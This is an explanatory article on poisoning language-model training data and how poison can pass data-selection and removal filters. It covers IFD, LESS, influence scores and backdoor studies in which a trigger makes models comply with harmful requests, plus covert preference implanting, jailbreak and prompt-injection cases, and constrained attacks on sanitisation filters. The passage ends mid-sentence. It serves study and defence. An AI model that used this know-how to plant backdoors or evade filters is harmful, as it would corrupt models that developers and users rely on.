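# Poisoned training data designed to survive difficulty-based and influence-based filters

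## What are data poisoning and data selection?

Data poisoning is an attack in which someone adds or alters training examples so that the trained machine-learning model behaves as they want. Data selection is a routine step in building these models, in which a developer gathers more examples than they need, scores each one with a program, and trains only on those with the best scores. When outsiders supply some of the examples, an attacker's examples can affect the model only if they score well enough to be selected.

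Researchers have mostly studied data poisoning and data selection separately. Ren, Lou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Characterizing and Defending Utility-Hijacking in Instruction-Tuning Data Selection* that poisoning studies tend to put the poisoned data directly into the training set, while selection studies tend to assume that data suppliers are honest.

### How a model learns from examples

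Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents, mostly web pages. The pretrained model continues text well but follows requests rather poorly, so developers train it further. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual order as instruction tuning followed by training on preferences.

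Instruction tuning trains a model on prompts paired with good answers. For example, a prompt might ask for the capital of Australia, with the answer "Canberra". If the model gives that answer a probability of 0.2, its *loss* on the example, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, is about 1.6. If the probability rises to 0.8, the loss falls to about 0.2. For a longer answer, the loss is the sum of the losses on each word-piece.

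To lower the loss, the training program uses the *gradient*, a list with one entry for every adjustable number (parameter) in the model. Each entry is the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter rises. An entry of 2 means that raising the parameter by 0.01 would raise the loss by about 0.02, so the program lowers the parameter slightly. Every example, poisoned or not, has its own gradient and influences how the parameters change.

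Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one answer marked as chosen and the other as rejected. In the older method, the developer first trains a separate reward model, which assigns a number to any answer. Its loss on a pair depends only on the reward gap, which is the chosen answer's reward minus the rejected one's. A gap of 2 gives a loss of about 0.13, a gap of 0 gives 0.69, and a gap of −2, where the reward model scores the rejected answer higher, gives 2.13. In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the instruction-tuned model.

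Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the instruction-tuned model and bases an answer's "reward" on how much more likely the answer has become since that copy was made. If training has doubled the probability of the chosen answer and halved that of the rejected one, the natural logarithms of those ratios are 0.69 and −0.69. The gap between the two rewards is then about 1.39 times a constant that the developer sets. DPO adjusts the language model directly to widen such gaps.

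### Poison and its suppliers

The behaviour an attacker wants to teach is the *payload*. It might be refusing harmless requests, repeating a false fact or writing insecure code. A payload can do more harm in a coding agent, a program that writes and runs software on a user's behalf. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses how poisoned datasets and model files can let an attacker run code on someone else's machine.

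A payload can be active all the time, or only when the input contains a signal that the attacker chose. The second kind is called a *backdoor*, and the signal is its *trigger*. Sanderson and colleagues used an instruction-tuning set of 24,500 examples, of which 4,500 taught the model to refuse harmful requests. After they poisoned 2% of those refusals, about 90 examples, the model complied with harmful requests more than 90% of the time when the prompt contained the trigger, and almost never without it. Clean preference training afterwards reduced the attack success rate to nearly zero. The backdoor came back when the researchers also poisoned the preference data by swapping the chosen and rejected answers on prompts with the trigger.

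Poison does not need to make up a fixed share of the training data. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, reports testing one backdoor on models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters and finding that as few as 250 documents poisoned every one. The choice of which examples to poison also matters. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) varied only this choice, keeping the model, the clean data and the number of poisoned examples fixed, and attack success ranged from 3% to 80%. The amount of poison a filter removes is therefore an unreliable measure of how well it works, since the few examples it leaves behind may be the strong ones.

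*Clean-label* poison is the hardest kind for a human checker to spot, because its labels or answers are correct. For example, an attacker can alter a few pixels of a correctly labelled photograph. Similarly, instruction examples with nothing harmful in them can still weaken a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection*, examined the gradients to see why. They found that some high-quality, innocent-looking examples push the model in much the same direction as openly harmful ones, especially in its lower and middle layers.

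Many people could put poisoned examples in front of a developer. Developers take instruction data from public datasets, data vendors and other models that generate examples automatically. They also pay crowd workers to write or compare answers. Users' conversations and ratings can become training examples and preference pairs too. INSS (2026), an Israeli institute for national security studies, also lists compromised vendors, data brokers and malicious annotators inside outsourced labelling firms. Any of these people could poison the data without access to the developer's computers, as long as the developer accepts what they supply.

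### Select, then train

The developer combines the examples from all suppliers into one *pool*. A *selector* scores each example, and the developer keeps a fixed fraction with the highest scores, the *budget*, for training. With a pool of 50,000 examples and a budget of 15%, the model trains on only 7,500.

Selectors use different criteria to choose training examples. Difficulty-based selectors favor examples whose answers are hard for a model to predict. Influence-based selectors estimate how training on an example would affect performance on tasks the developer cares about. Others use a language model, or a smaller model trained to imitate one, to grade the quality of the writing.

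The most obvious reason to select data is that training time grows with the number of examples. Another is that more data doesn't reliably make a better model. Ren and colleagues cite earlier work in which training on small, well-chosen sets matched training on everything, and they note that training on a whole pool can even hurt performance. Developers also trust the selector to leave out harmful material, which is reasonable when the material is there by accident but much less so when someone wrote it with the selector in mind.

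### Looking normal and looking valuable

Selectors are easy to confuse with *removal filters*, which delete examples that look suspicious or abnormal and keep the rest. Both discard data, but an attacker must make poisoned examples look ordinary to get past a removal filter and make them stand out as useful to be chosen by a selector.

If a removal filter deletes the strangest 5% of the pool of 50,000, the attacker only needs to make a poisoned example look average. A selector that keeps the top 15% would discard that same example, along with most of the honest data. To reach training, the example would have to outscore about 42,500 others. The score it needs depends on what everyone else submitted and how much data the developer chose to keep, and the attacker sees neither.

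Selection makes poisoning harder when the poison is carelessly made. Ren and colleagues explain that a poisoned example must score highly and still teach the payload when the model trains on it, and that these demands conflict. Rewriting an example to raise its score tends to weaken the payload, while a blunt payload tends to lower the score. When Li and colleagues ran harmful data through several quality selectors, openly harmful examples likewise tended to score low, and stricter selection generally removed more of them, though never reliably all. Harmful examples that looked benign had scores that overlapped heavily with those of ordinary good data, so a developer could remove them only by discarding a lot of good data as well.

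An attacker can also gain more from a selector than from a removal filter. With a removal filter, the best outcome for the attacker is that the poison stays in the dataset. A selector discards most of the clean data, so if it keeps poison at a higher rate than clean data, poison's share of the training set rises.

A developer can use both a selection filter and a removal filter, which should limit the attacker's options. If an example is very hard for a model to predict, a difficulty-based selector may keep it, but a removal filter may discard it as unusual for the same reason. How much this limits the attacker depends on the particular filters.

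### What the attacker knows

Work in this field usually assumes that the attacker can only submit examples. In Ren and colleagues' version, the attacker cannot alter the selector, the training code or the clean data, and never learns which examples the developer kept. How well the attacker can predict the selector's scores varies.

In the best case for the attacker, they know the selector and can run an exact copy. This is plausible because many selectors come from published papers with public code. A copy lets the attacker compare a hundred drafts of a poisoned example and submit the best one, although it doesn't reveal the cutoff.

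An attacker without the exact selector can use a *surrogate*, another model or scoring method that they hope ranks examples similarly. How well this works depends on how closely the two sets of scores agree. The attacker may also get only coarse feedback, such as a grade of high, medium or low instead of a precise number. An attacker who knows nothing about the selector has to write examples that seem good by general standards and hope they are selected.

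Ren and colleagues did not study an attacker who gets only occasional accept-or-reject decisions, spread over many rounds. This gap is unfortunate because the situation seems close to that of an ordinary data vendor, who finds out over months which batches the customer pays for.

Attackers also differ in what they know about the model. Muhamed and colleagues distinguish attackers who can see the model's parameters and gradients from those who can only train a model on candidate poison and measure how well the attack worked. An attacker might have an excellent copy of the selector but know very little about the model the developer will train, or the other way round.

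### Has it happened?

As of December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of an outsider's poisoned data getting past a filter and into the training of a deployed model, although many stories sound similar.

Many of them involve live search. In *Poisoning AI Training Data*, Bruce Schneier relays the account of someone who published a web page of invented facts about hot-dog-eating journalists and found leading chatbots repeating them within 24 hours. Developers don't retrain and release a model in a day, so the chatbots almost certainly looked the page up. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes coordinated groups that try to feed misinformation to language models. Its main example is a Reddit community with 46,000 followers, devoted to data poisoning and debates about AI scrapers. The success it reports also involved live search, with a false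 claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies appearing in a search engine's AI summary.

Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from Twitter conversations as they happened, and in 2016 a coordinated group poisoned it by teaching it to post racist abuse within 16 hours of its launch. INSS attributes the failure to unfiltered input, so Tay is a poor example of poisoning that beats a filter.

The closest claim concerns R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In *Poison in the Pipeline*, Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025) report that R1, running without an internet connection, dropped its safeguards when a prompt mentioned Pliny, who publishes jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules). They conclude that DeepSeek had trained on Pliny's public collection. They may be right, but they infer this from the model's answers, have no training records, and don't identify any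 filter that the text got past. A similar trick on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max used search. In The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics*, the security researcher Vitaly Simonovich calls this indirect prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in a page it reads.

The Pravda network, a set of pro-Russian websites, published 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently to get them into training data. INSS treats this as successful poisoning, but its evidence is chatbots' answers, which could come from web searches instead of training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes how the developers of that multilingual model filtered the network's sites out of their training data as a precaution.

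Two studies come closer to real pipelines. The developers of the open model Apertus put 50 harmless test conversations into their own pretraining data, twice each, to see whether the effects would last (*Apertus*, 2025). In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues estimated how often a poisoned comment on a web page would end up in a pretraining set. They simulated the comments instead of posting them, then ran the pages through the filters used to build Dolma 3, a large open dataset.

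About 3.4% of pages had comments, and 72% of the planted comments survived the conversion from web page to plain text. Three successive rounds of filtering then let through 28.8%, 40.4% and 47.1%, or 5.5% overall. Together, these rates mean that about 0.13% of attempts succeed, so an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to land 250 documents, which is well within reach of automated tools. Pages with ordinary comments passed the filters at a similar rate, 7.2%, so passing seems to have depended on the page and hardly at all on the poison. The filters were applied to pretraining text, and most removed whatever missed a fixed threshold, so the figures don't carry over to a selector that ranks instruction data.

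The lack of a confirmed case is not very reassuring. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) notes that a backdoored model behaves normally under almost all conditions. A developer could therefore ship one and have no reason to check for a backdoor.

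## How do filters measure difficulty and influence?

Developers compute difficulty and influence scores mostly from the loss and the gradient, which ordinary training already uses. An attacker who knows the formula can tell what kind of example the filter will keep.

### Loss, entropy and margin

The simplest difficulty score is the loss on the answer. A long answer would have a high total loss just for being long, so selectors usually take the average over its word-pieces:

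L(A|Q) = −(1/N) × [log P(w₁ | Q) + log P(w₂ | Q, w₁) + … + log P(w_N | Q, w₁, …, w_N₋₁)]

Q is the instruction, and A is the answer, made up of word-pieces w₁ to w_N. Some selectors use *perplexity*, which is e raised to the power of the average loss. An average loss of 1.6 gives a perplexity of about 5, meaning the model is roughly as uncertain at each step as if it were choosing among five equally likely word-pieces. Loss and perplexity rank examples in the same order. Both are high when the model assigns low probability to the answer's word-pieces, which can happen, for example, because the answer contains a rare fact, is oddly worded, or is wrong.

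*Entropy* measures how spread out the model's predictions are, regardless of the recorded answer. If the model gives the possible answers probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …). With two possible answers, it peaks at 0.69 when the model is split evenly and falls to 0.33 when the split is 90 to 10. The *margin* is the probability of the model's most likely answer minus that of the second most likely, so a small margin marks a hard example. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (Qi, Xu and Jin, 2025) applies similar reasoning to preference pairs and keeps those with small reward gaps. Some developers of reasoning models measure difficulty by how often a model solves a problem.

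These scores can give very different results for the same example. Suppose a model is 95% sure that a film review is positive, and someone has labelled it negative. The loss is very high, at 3.0, but the entropy is only 0.20 and the margin is 0.9, so a selector based on entropy or margin would treat the review as easy.

### Gradient norm and error norm

Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, introduced two difficulty scores for image classifiers. GraNd, short for "gradient normed", is the length, or norm, of an example's gradient, averaged over several training runs:

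GraNd = average of ‖g‖, where ‖g‖ = √(g₁² + g₂² + …)

Removing one example from a training step changes the loss on any other example by at most a constant times the length of the removed example's gradient. An example with a tiny gradient therefore can't matter much at that step, but one with a large gradient may not matter much either, because the gradients of different examples can cancel out.

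EL2N, the error norm, is cheaper because it needs only the model's predictions:

EL2N = average of ‖p − y‖

Here p is the list of probabilities that the model gives to the possible labels, and y is a list with 1 for the recorded label and 0 for the others. Say a photograph has the label "cat", and the model gives cat 0.7, dog 0.2 and fox 0.1. The errors, p − y, are −0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the score is 0.37. If someone had labelled the same photograph "dog", the errors would be 0.7, −0.8 and 0.1, and the score would be 1.07, out of a maximum of 1.41.

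Paul and colleagues used EL2N scores from a few passes into training to discard half of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, without losing accuracy. They also reported that GraNd worked before any training. In *Does "Deep Learning on a Data Diet" reproduce?*, Kirsch (2023) could not reproduce the GraNd result and traced it to a software bug, and Paul and colleagues corrected their paper.

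### Instruction-following difficulty

A high loss can come from the answer alone. A poem full of unusual words is hard to predict whatever the instruction was. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *From Quantity to Quality*, tried to remove this effect with instruction-following difficulty (IFD), which divides the loss on an answer given its instruction by the loss on the answer alone:

IFD = L(A|Q) / L(A)

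If the loss is 2.0 without the instruction and 1.2 with it, the IFD is 0.6. If the instruction reduces the loss only to 1.9, the IFD is 0.95, and the selector ranks the example higher. A high score means the instruction gives the model little help.

An IFD score above 1 means that the instruction makes the answer harder to predict. Li, Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the instruction and answer don't belong together, and discard the example. *Quality over Quantity* (2026), which describes a selector for chip-design code, uses the same cutoff. The best possible score is therefore just below 1, close to the scores of discarded examples. Even below the cutoff, a high score may be a bad sign, because *How Instruction and Reasoning Data shape Post-Training* (2025) interprets high IFD as suggesting an ambiguous or unhelpful instruction.

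The score also depends on the model that computes it. Li, Zhang and colleagues first trained theirs briefly on about 1,000 varied examples, but they cite later work in which weak models gave scores consistent with those of strong ones. *How Instruction and Reasoning Data shape Post-Training* used a small version of GPT-2, a model from 2019. Using a small model saves developers money, but it also lets an attacker run a decent surrogate for the scoring model on a laptop.

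*What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) defines IFD as a ratio of perplexities instead of losses. Both definitions put the cutoff at 1, but they can rank examples differently. If the instruction lowers one example's loss from 2.0 to 1.2 and another's from 0.6 to 0.3, the ratios of losses are 0.6 and 0.5, while the ratios of perplexities are 0.45 and 0.74, which reverses the order. An attacker who used the wrong definition would misjudge some examples.

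To test IFD, Li, Zhang and colleagues trained one model on the top 5% of Alpaca, a set of 52,002 instruction examples that an OpenAI model had generated, and compared it with a model trained on the whole set. Three human raters judged both models' answers to 100 prompts. By majority vote, they preferred the 5% model on 49 prompts and the full-data model on 26. But the 5% model scored lower on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, with 36.5 against 41.7.

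### Influence functions and gradient similarity

Unlike these difficulty scores, influence scores depend on what the developer wants the model to be good at, because the developer first supplies a few target examples, such as sample questions from a medical exam.

The classical influence function comes from statistics. It estimates how the loss on a target example would change if a training example counted slightly more and the developer then retrained the model to completion. With the sign arranged so that a high score is good, it is:

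influence(z, z′) = g(z′) · H⁻¹ g(z)

Here g(z) is the gradient of the training example, g(z′) is the gradient of the target example, and H is the *Hessian*, a table of how each entry of the overall training gradient changes with each parameter. In directions where the loss curves sharply, even a small move raises the loss a lot, so retraining would barely shift the parameters that way. Multiplying by the inverse of H therefore shrinks the example's effect in sharply curved directions and enlarges it in flat ones.

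For a model with 7 billion parameters, the Hessian has 49 billion billion entries, far too many to store. Researchers have found ways to approximate it, but *LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) notes that influence functions still require a lot of computation for language models and that several studies have questioned how robust and effective they are.

A much cheaper estimate drops the Hessian and looks only one training step ahead. Plain gradient descent moves the parameters by −η g(z), where η is the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the step. The loss on the target then changes by approximately:

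change in target loss ≈ −η × g(z′) · g(z)

To compute the *dot product* on the right, you multiply the two gradients entry by entry and add up the results. A positive dot product means the step lowers the target's loss. *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) describes this calculation as one of the most efficient ways to estimate an example's contribution.

Xia and colleagues' selector, LESS, modifies the dot product in two ways. First, developers usually train language models with Adam, an optimizer that rescales each parameter's step using recent gradients, so LESS uses Adam's step for the training example instead of the raw gradient. Second, LESS replaces the dot product with *cosine similarity*, which is the dot product divided by the lengths of the two vectors. Cosine similarity runs from −1 to 1 and depends only on direction. This matters because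 an example's gradient is an average over its word-pieces, and that average tends to be small for long answers. With the dot product, short answers were selected too often, and the trained models did worse.

To run LESS, the developer does the following:

1. Train the model briefly on a random 5% of the pool, saving a copy after each of four passes.
2. For each copy, compute a vector for every example in the pool, using a small set of add-on parameters instead of the whole model, and compress it to 8,192 numbers.
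3. Compare these vectors with the average gradient of the target examples for each subtask, and combine the similarities from the four copies.
4. Give each example the score of its best-matching subtask, and keep the top 5%.

Only an example's best match counts, so it can be selected even if it is useless for every other subtask. Computing the gradients for a pool of about 270,000 examples took 48 hours on one A100 graphics processor. *LESSER* (2026) describes a variant that uses only the gradients of the model's output layer and is competitive with the original.

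The matches can be less obvious than those from a search by topic. When the target was a Bengali question about a passage, methods that compared words or internal representations picked Bengali examples from unrelated tasks, including hate-speech detection. LESS picked an English example of the same task.

### A worked example

Imagine a model with only two parameters and a target example whose gradient is (1, 0). The pool contains four examples:

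| Example | Gradient | Norm | Dot product | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: easy and relevant | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| B: hard and partly relevant | (3, 4) | 5.0 | 3.0 | 0.60 |
| C: hard and relevant | (4, 2) | 4.5 | 4.0 | 0.89 |
| D: mislabelled | (−6, 8) | 10.0 | −6.0 | −0.60 |

C has a norm of √(4² + 2²), or about 4.47. Its dot product with the target is 4 × 1 + 2 × 0 = 4, so its cosine similarity is 4 divided by 4.47, or about 0.89.

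The gradient norm ranks the examples D, B, C, A. The dot product ranks them C, B, A, D, and cosine similarity ranks them A, C, B, D. If the developer could keep only one example, they would keep a different one under each score.

With a learning rate of 0.01, a step on C lowers the target's loss by about 0.04, while a step on D raises it by about 0.06. The gradient norm still ranks D first because it depends only on the size of the gradient, not on the target. A has the highest cosine similarity, but a step on it lowers the loss by only 0.005. LESS ignores gradient size to avoid penalising long answers, but this can favour examples that teach the model very little.

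An attacker therefore needs a different approach for each score. Writing text that the model predicts very poorly may be enough to produce a large gradient norm. A high cosine similarity requires the poison's gradient to point the same way as the target's, however poorly the model predicts the text.

### Asking a model for a rating

*Reclaiming Low-Quality Instruction Data with Rule-Guided LLM Reconstruction* (2025) describes two quality scorers. AlpaGasus uses ratings from a language model, and DEITA uses one model to score complexity and another to score quality. DataMan is a model trained to grade text on a list of quality criteria.

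Ren and colleagues include AlpaGasus and DEITA among the six selectors in their attack experiments, alongside IFD and LESS.

### Why mistakes and oddities score high

In the photograph example, changing the label from "cat" to "dog" nearly tripled the error norm. Once a model has learned a task fairly well, wrong labels produce some of the largest losses and gradients in the pool, but so do correct labels on hard examples. The loss measures only the mismatch between prediction and label, so a large loss doesn't show which of the two is wrong.

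Paul and colleagues sorted CIFAR-10 by error norm and trained on a window of 40% of the images at a time, moving from easy images towards hard ones. Accuracy rose until the window included the hardest images. The best window left out about 500 of these, and it left out more when the researchers randomly changed 10% of the labels. The highest-scoring images included mislabelled ones, but also correctly labelled ones with unusual backgrounds or camera angles.

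Outliers also tend to have a lot of influence, because an outlier may be the only example pushing the parameters in its direction. If you remove an ordinary example, the model still learns the same thing from many similar ones. Wang and colleagues point out that one of the first uses of the influence function, in 1977, was to detect outliers in data. Xia and colleagues mention that earlier researchers used the dot-product formula to find mislabelled data, so nearly the same calculation can find both examples worth keeping and examples worth fixing.

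The sign of the dot product provides a small check that a difficulty score lacks. In the worked example, a selector designed to lower the target's loss would reject D because its dot product is negative.

Developers have two main ways of dealing with this. One is to drop the extreme tail, as the IFD cutoff does. The other, which Paul and colleagues suggest, is to choose which range of scores to keep by checking performance on separate validation data. They warn against discarding high-scoring examples without such a check, because a strange-looking example may be the only representative of a rare but real group.

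Another option is to mix in diverse examples, which also deals with near-copies. LESS would give two near-copies equally high scores, even though the second adds little to the first. A developer can group similar examples into clusters and take some from each, or cycle through the target examples and take the best remaining match for each. *Train on Validation (ToV)* (2025) tests a simpler method that fills half of the training set with the highest-scoring examples and half with random ones. This did better than using only the highest-scoring examples in three of five instruction-tuning setups.

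Removing the highest-scoring examples should eliminate the crudest poison, such as an answer unrelated to its instruction. An attacker can still try to write poison whose score is high but below the cutoff.

### Do selectors beat random choice?

When Xia and colleagues used the same model for scoring and training, LESS beat random selection by 0.6 to 3.7 percentage points across three models and three tests. The pool was fairly small, and later studies with larger pools have found much less favorable results for selection methods in general.

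Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, chose 10,000 examples for each of seven tests and trained Llama 2 7B on them. They did this with a pool of 200,000 examples and again with the full 5.8 million. The average scores were:

| Selector | Pool of 200,000 | Pool of 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|
| Random, balanced across sources | 42.2 | 41.1 |
| Highest perplexity | 34.2 | 30.4 |
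| Middle perplexity | 39.4 | 38.9 |
| IFD | 38.7 | 35.8 |
| LESS | 44.2 | too expensive to run |
| RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 |

RDS+, which compares a model's internal representations of the pool examples with those of the target examples, performed clearly best. Choosing examples from the middle of the perplexity range worked much better than choosing from the top, which supports removing the highest-perplexity examples, but it still did worse than random selection. All results except those for random selection come from single training runs, so LESS's two-point lead is less certain than the large shortfalls for perplexity.

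Both difficulty scores performed worse as the pool grew. A likely reason is that the budget fell from 5% of the pool to under 0.2%, which left only the most extreme examples. IFD's average also obscures differences between tests. IFD scored 45.9 to balanced random selection's 33.2 on AlpacaEval, where a model judges open-ended replies, but 57.9 to its 80.6 on the reading test SQuAD. In the original IFD experiment, results were also better when raters compared answers and worse on MMLU.

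Other studies mostly agree. In *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (2024), no method consistently beat random selection by more than 1% on large, varied pools. In *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), Wu, Zhang and colleagues trained three models of 1 to 3 billion parameters on examples selected from a pool of 90,000. All three models averaged lower on reasoning tests when trained on the examples with the highest IFD than on a random selection. In contrast, *The Harder The Better* (2025) reports that AlpaGasus and a selector for harder examples both beat a random 5% of Alpaca. Alpaca is small and comes from a single source, which may explain some of the difference.

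Pandia, Misra and Ettinger offer an explanation for the weak results in *Rethinking Data Selection* (2026). They tested five difficulty scores, including perplexity but not IFD, GraNd or EL2N. On three question-answering datasets, random selection was often the best method and always competitive. They then clustered the data and measured how much the mix of clusters in each selected set differed from the mix in the whole pool. The more it differed, the worse the model did, with rank correlations between −0.71 and −0.90. Hard examples seem to come from a narrow part of the pool, so a model that trains only on them misses the rest.

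The results on Tülu 3, a more varied instruction dataset, were mixed. With a budget of 1%, the highest-perplexity examples scored 11.5 on the reasoning test BBH, against 47.4 for random ones, but the two were level by 10%. On HumanEval, a programming test, random selection still led at 25%, by 37.5 to 31.4. Taking one random example from each of many clusters scored 40.2. Pandia and colleagues also tried taking the highest-perplexity example from each cluster, which didn't help and sometimes hurt, so adding diversity doesn't necessarily make up for the weaknesses of a difficulty score.

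LESS has held up better, at least with small budgets. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues, 2026) compared its gradient similarities with two methods based on internal representations or text embeddings. Only the gradient similarities reliably predicted how much a set of examples would lower the loss on the targets, though a lower loss didn't always mean better answers. LESS's advantage over random choice was largest with budgets of a few hundred or a few thousand examples and shrank as the budget approached 10,000. With a different pool, the methods that use less compute matched or beat it.

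Nayak and colleagues also found that LESS's original rule, which keeps the examples with the highest single match to any target, often did worse than selecting examples for each target in turn. The original rule may keep examples that suit only some of the targets.

Most of these experiments used models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about the largest models. Still, a developer with a large, varied pool of data and no particular target could probably choose examples at random and lose little performance compared with using a difficulty score. Random selection would also prevent an attacker from improving a poisoned example's chances of being chosen by rewriting it. It would reduce performance more for a developer who has a narrow target and can train on only a few thousand examples, since LESS does best in that setting.

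## Can poison pass filters that remove suspicious data?

Research on poison designed to get past filters began with filters that remove suspicious data. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) studied such poison systematically in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, building on an attack they had published a year earlier. They used linear classifiers, which are far simpler than language models. A linear spam detector, for example, gives each word a weight, adds up the weights of the words in an email, and labels the email spam if the total is above zero.

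The attacker wants the classifier to make as many mistakes as possible on ordinary inputs, and can add poisoned examples amounting to at most 3% of the clean training set. The attacker also sees the clean data and the test data and knows how the defender trains, which is more than a real attacker would usually know. The defender gives every example an anomaly score, deletes the most anomalous 5% of each class, and trains on the rest.

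### Five filters and how poison got past them

Koh and colleagues tested five ways of computing the anomaly score:

- The *distance filter* deletes examples that are far from the average of their class.
- The *slab filter* also measures distance from the class average, but only along the line that joins the two class averages, because that direction matters most for telling the classes apart.
- The *loss filter* trains a model on the whole dataset, poison included, and deletes the examples that the model fits worst.
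- The *SVD filter*, named after singular-value decomposition, finds the few directions that account for most of the variation in the data and deletes examples that those directions describe poorly.
- The *nearest-neighbour filter* deletes examples that are far from their fifth-nearest neighbour.

None of the earlier attacks tested got past these filters, largely because the attacks' designers hadn't accounted for them. One popular method adjusted each poisoned example separately, which left the examples scattered and easy to detect as isolated points. Another repeatedly added the example that the current model fit worst, and the loss filter caught these examples. On Enron, a dataset with 4,137 training emails, the error was about 3% without poison, and neither method raised it much above 10%.

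Attackers can solve part of the problem by clustering several similar poisoned examples together. Each example then has close neighbours even if it is far from all the clean data, so the nearest-neighbour filter keeps it. The cluster also shifts the SVD filter's main directions towards itself and makes the model more likely to fit the poison, since fitting one example in the cluster means fitting them all.

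Koh and colleagues proved that clustering the poisoned examples doesn't weaken the attack for two common kinds of linear classifier, support vector machines and logistic regression. Suppose the set of examples that the filter accepts in each class is convex, meaning that it has no dents or holes. Then an attacker who can produce a model with some number of poisoned examples can produce the same model by placing that many examples or fewer at just two points, one for each class.

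Clustering doesn't fool the distance and slab filters, because 3% poison barely moves the class averages. To get past these, Koh and colleagues wrote the filter into the attacker's optimisation problem as a constraint:

maximise L(θ̂, test data), subject to s(z) < τ for every poisoned example z

Here s(z) is the anomaly score of example z, τ is the cutoff above which the filter deletes an example, and θ̂ is the set of parameters the defender gets by training on the clean and poisoned data. The attacker looks for the most harmful examples among those the filter would keep. Solving this problem exactly is impractical because every change to the poison also changes θ̂, so the paper develops three approximations. The slowest took 286 minutes to find poison that raised the Enron error to 17%, and the fastest took 27 seconds.

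With 3% poison, the strongest attack raised the error from 3% to 24% on Enron and from 12% to 29% on IMDB, a set of film reviews classified as positive or negative. Both results are against whichever filter limited the damage most.

The poison did less damage on image data. The error rose from 1% to 8% on pictures of dogs and fish, and hardly changed on handwritten 1s and 7s. The researchers had already proved that, for the handwritten digits, the distance and slab filters together prevent serious damage from small amounts of poison. They suspect that text is easier to attack because it has many more features and its classes overlap more. So a removal filter can work well, but developers can't assume it will work on their own data.

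These results don't carry over directly to language models. An attacker can compute a linear classifier's parameters in advance because there is a single best set, but a neural network can end up with quite different parameters if the defender changes the random seed. The filters were also fully automatic, and a person reading the data could have noticed a poisoned email, because it was a list of word counts that might not fit any grammatical sentence.

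### Why poison need not have a high loss

Whether a loss filter removes a poisoned example can depend on which model computes the loss. This filter looks like the hardest one to evade because an example must conflict with what a model would otherwise have learned in order to change it, and such examples normally have a high loss.

An attacker could add 124 emails full of office vocabulary, labelled as spam, to the Enron data. A model trained only on the clean emails might give their "spam" label a probability of 0.1, for a loss of 2.3. But the loss filter uses a model trained on all the data, including the added emails. If they have shifted that model's weights enough to raise the probability to 0.7, their loss is only 0.36 and they no longer stand out. The same shift makes the model classify legitimate office emails as spam.

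Koh and colleagues produced this effect deliberately. They chose a faulty model they wanted the defender to end up with, then allowed only poison that this model would fit well. The restriction made the attack much stronger. It produced an error of at least 23.7% on Enron under every filter, whereas the same method without the restriction reached only 10.0% when the defender used the loss filter.

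For this to work, the attacker has to predict the defender's model fairly accurately. The loss filter greatly reduced the damage when the defender trained with a single pass over the data or used a different loss function from the one the attacker expected. The attacks still worked against the other four filters. A loss filter is therefore most useful to a developer who keeps their training method secret.

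### Phantom Transfer

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested removal filters on language models. They aimed to make a model favour a particular target without anyone noticing from the training data. The four main targets were Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Joseph Stalin and the United Kingdom.

The attack builds on *subliminal learning*, an earlier finding that a model can pick up another model's preferences from text that seems unrelated to them. A model instructed to love the target wrote short answers to ordinary prompts, and the researchers deleted the answers that revealed the target. The remaining answers looked like a dataset for teaching a model to be concise.

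They trained GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemma 3 (12 billion parameters) and OLMo 2 (13 billion) on this data. They then asked each model 50 versions of a question such as "What is your favourite religion?" and counted how often it named the target. Averaged over 32 training runs, the models named the target 51% of the time, compared with 0.25% for models trained on clean data. But the strength of the attack was hard to predict. When they tried 30 public figures as targets on a larger Gemma model, mentions rose by 54 percentage points for Neil Armstrong and not at all for Pablo Picasso.

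Draganov and colleagues then applied several kinds of filter before training. A word-frequency filter deleted examples containing words that were unusually common compared with a reference dataset. A language model acting as a judge read each example and decided whether to delete it. Both filters had a basic and an informed version. The informed word-frequency filter used a clean version of the same dataset as its reference, and the informed judge received a full description of the attack and its target. Another language model paraphrased every answer without removing any.

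They also tried four detectors based on *representations*, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes from a text. Similar texts usually get similar numbers. *Activation clustering* divides the representations into groups and treats a group that stands apart as poison. *Spectral signatures* finds the direction in which the representations vary most and deletes the examples that lie furthest along it. SPECTRE refines spectral signatures so that the poison distorts the calculation less. *Isolation forest* repeatedly splits the data at random and flags examples that soon end up alone. The last filter was a small model trained on actual poison for all four targets.

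The attack success rates for GPT-4.1 Mini, the only model tested with every filter, were:

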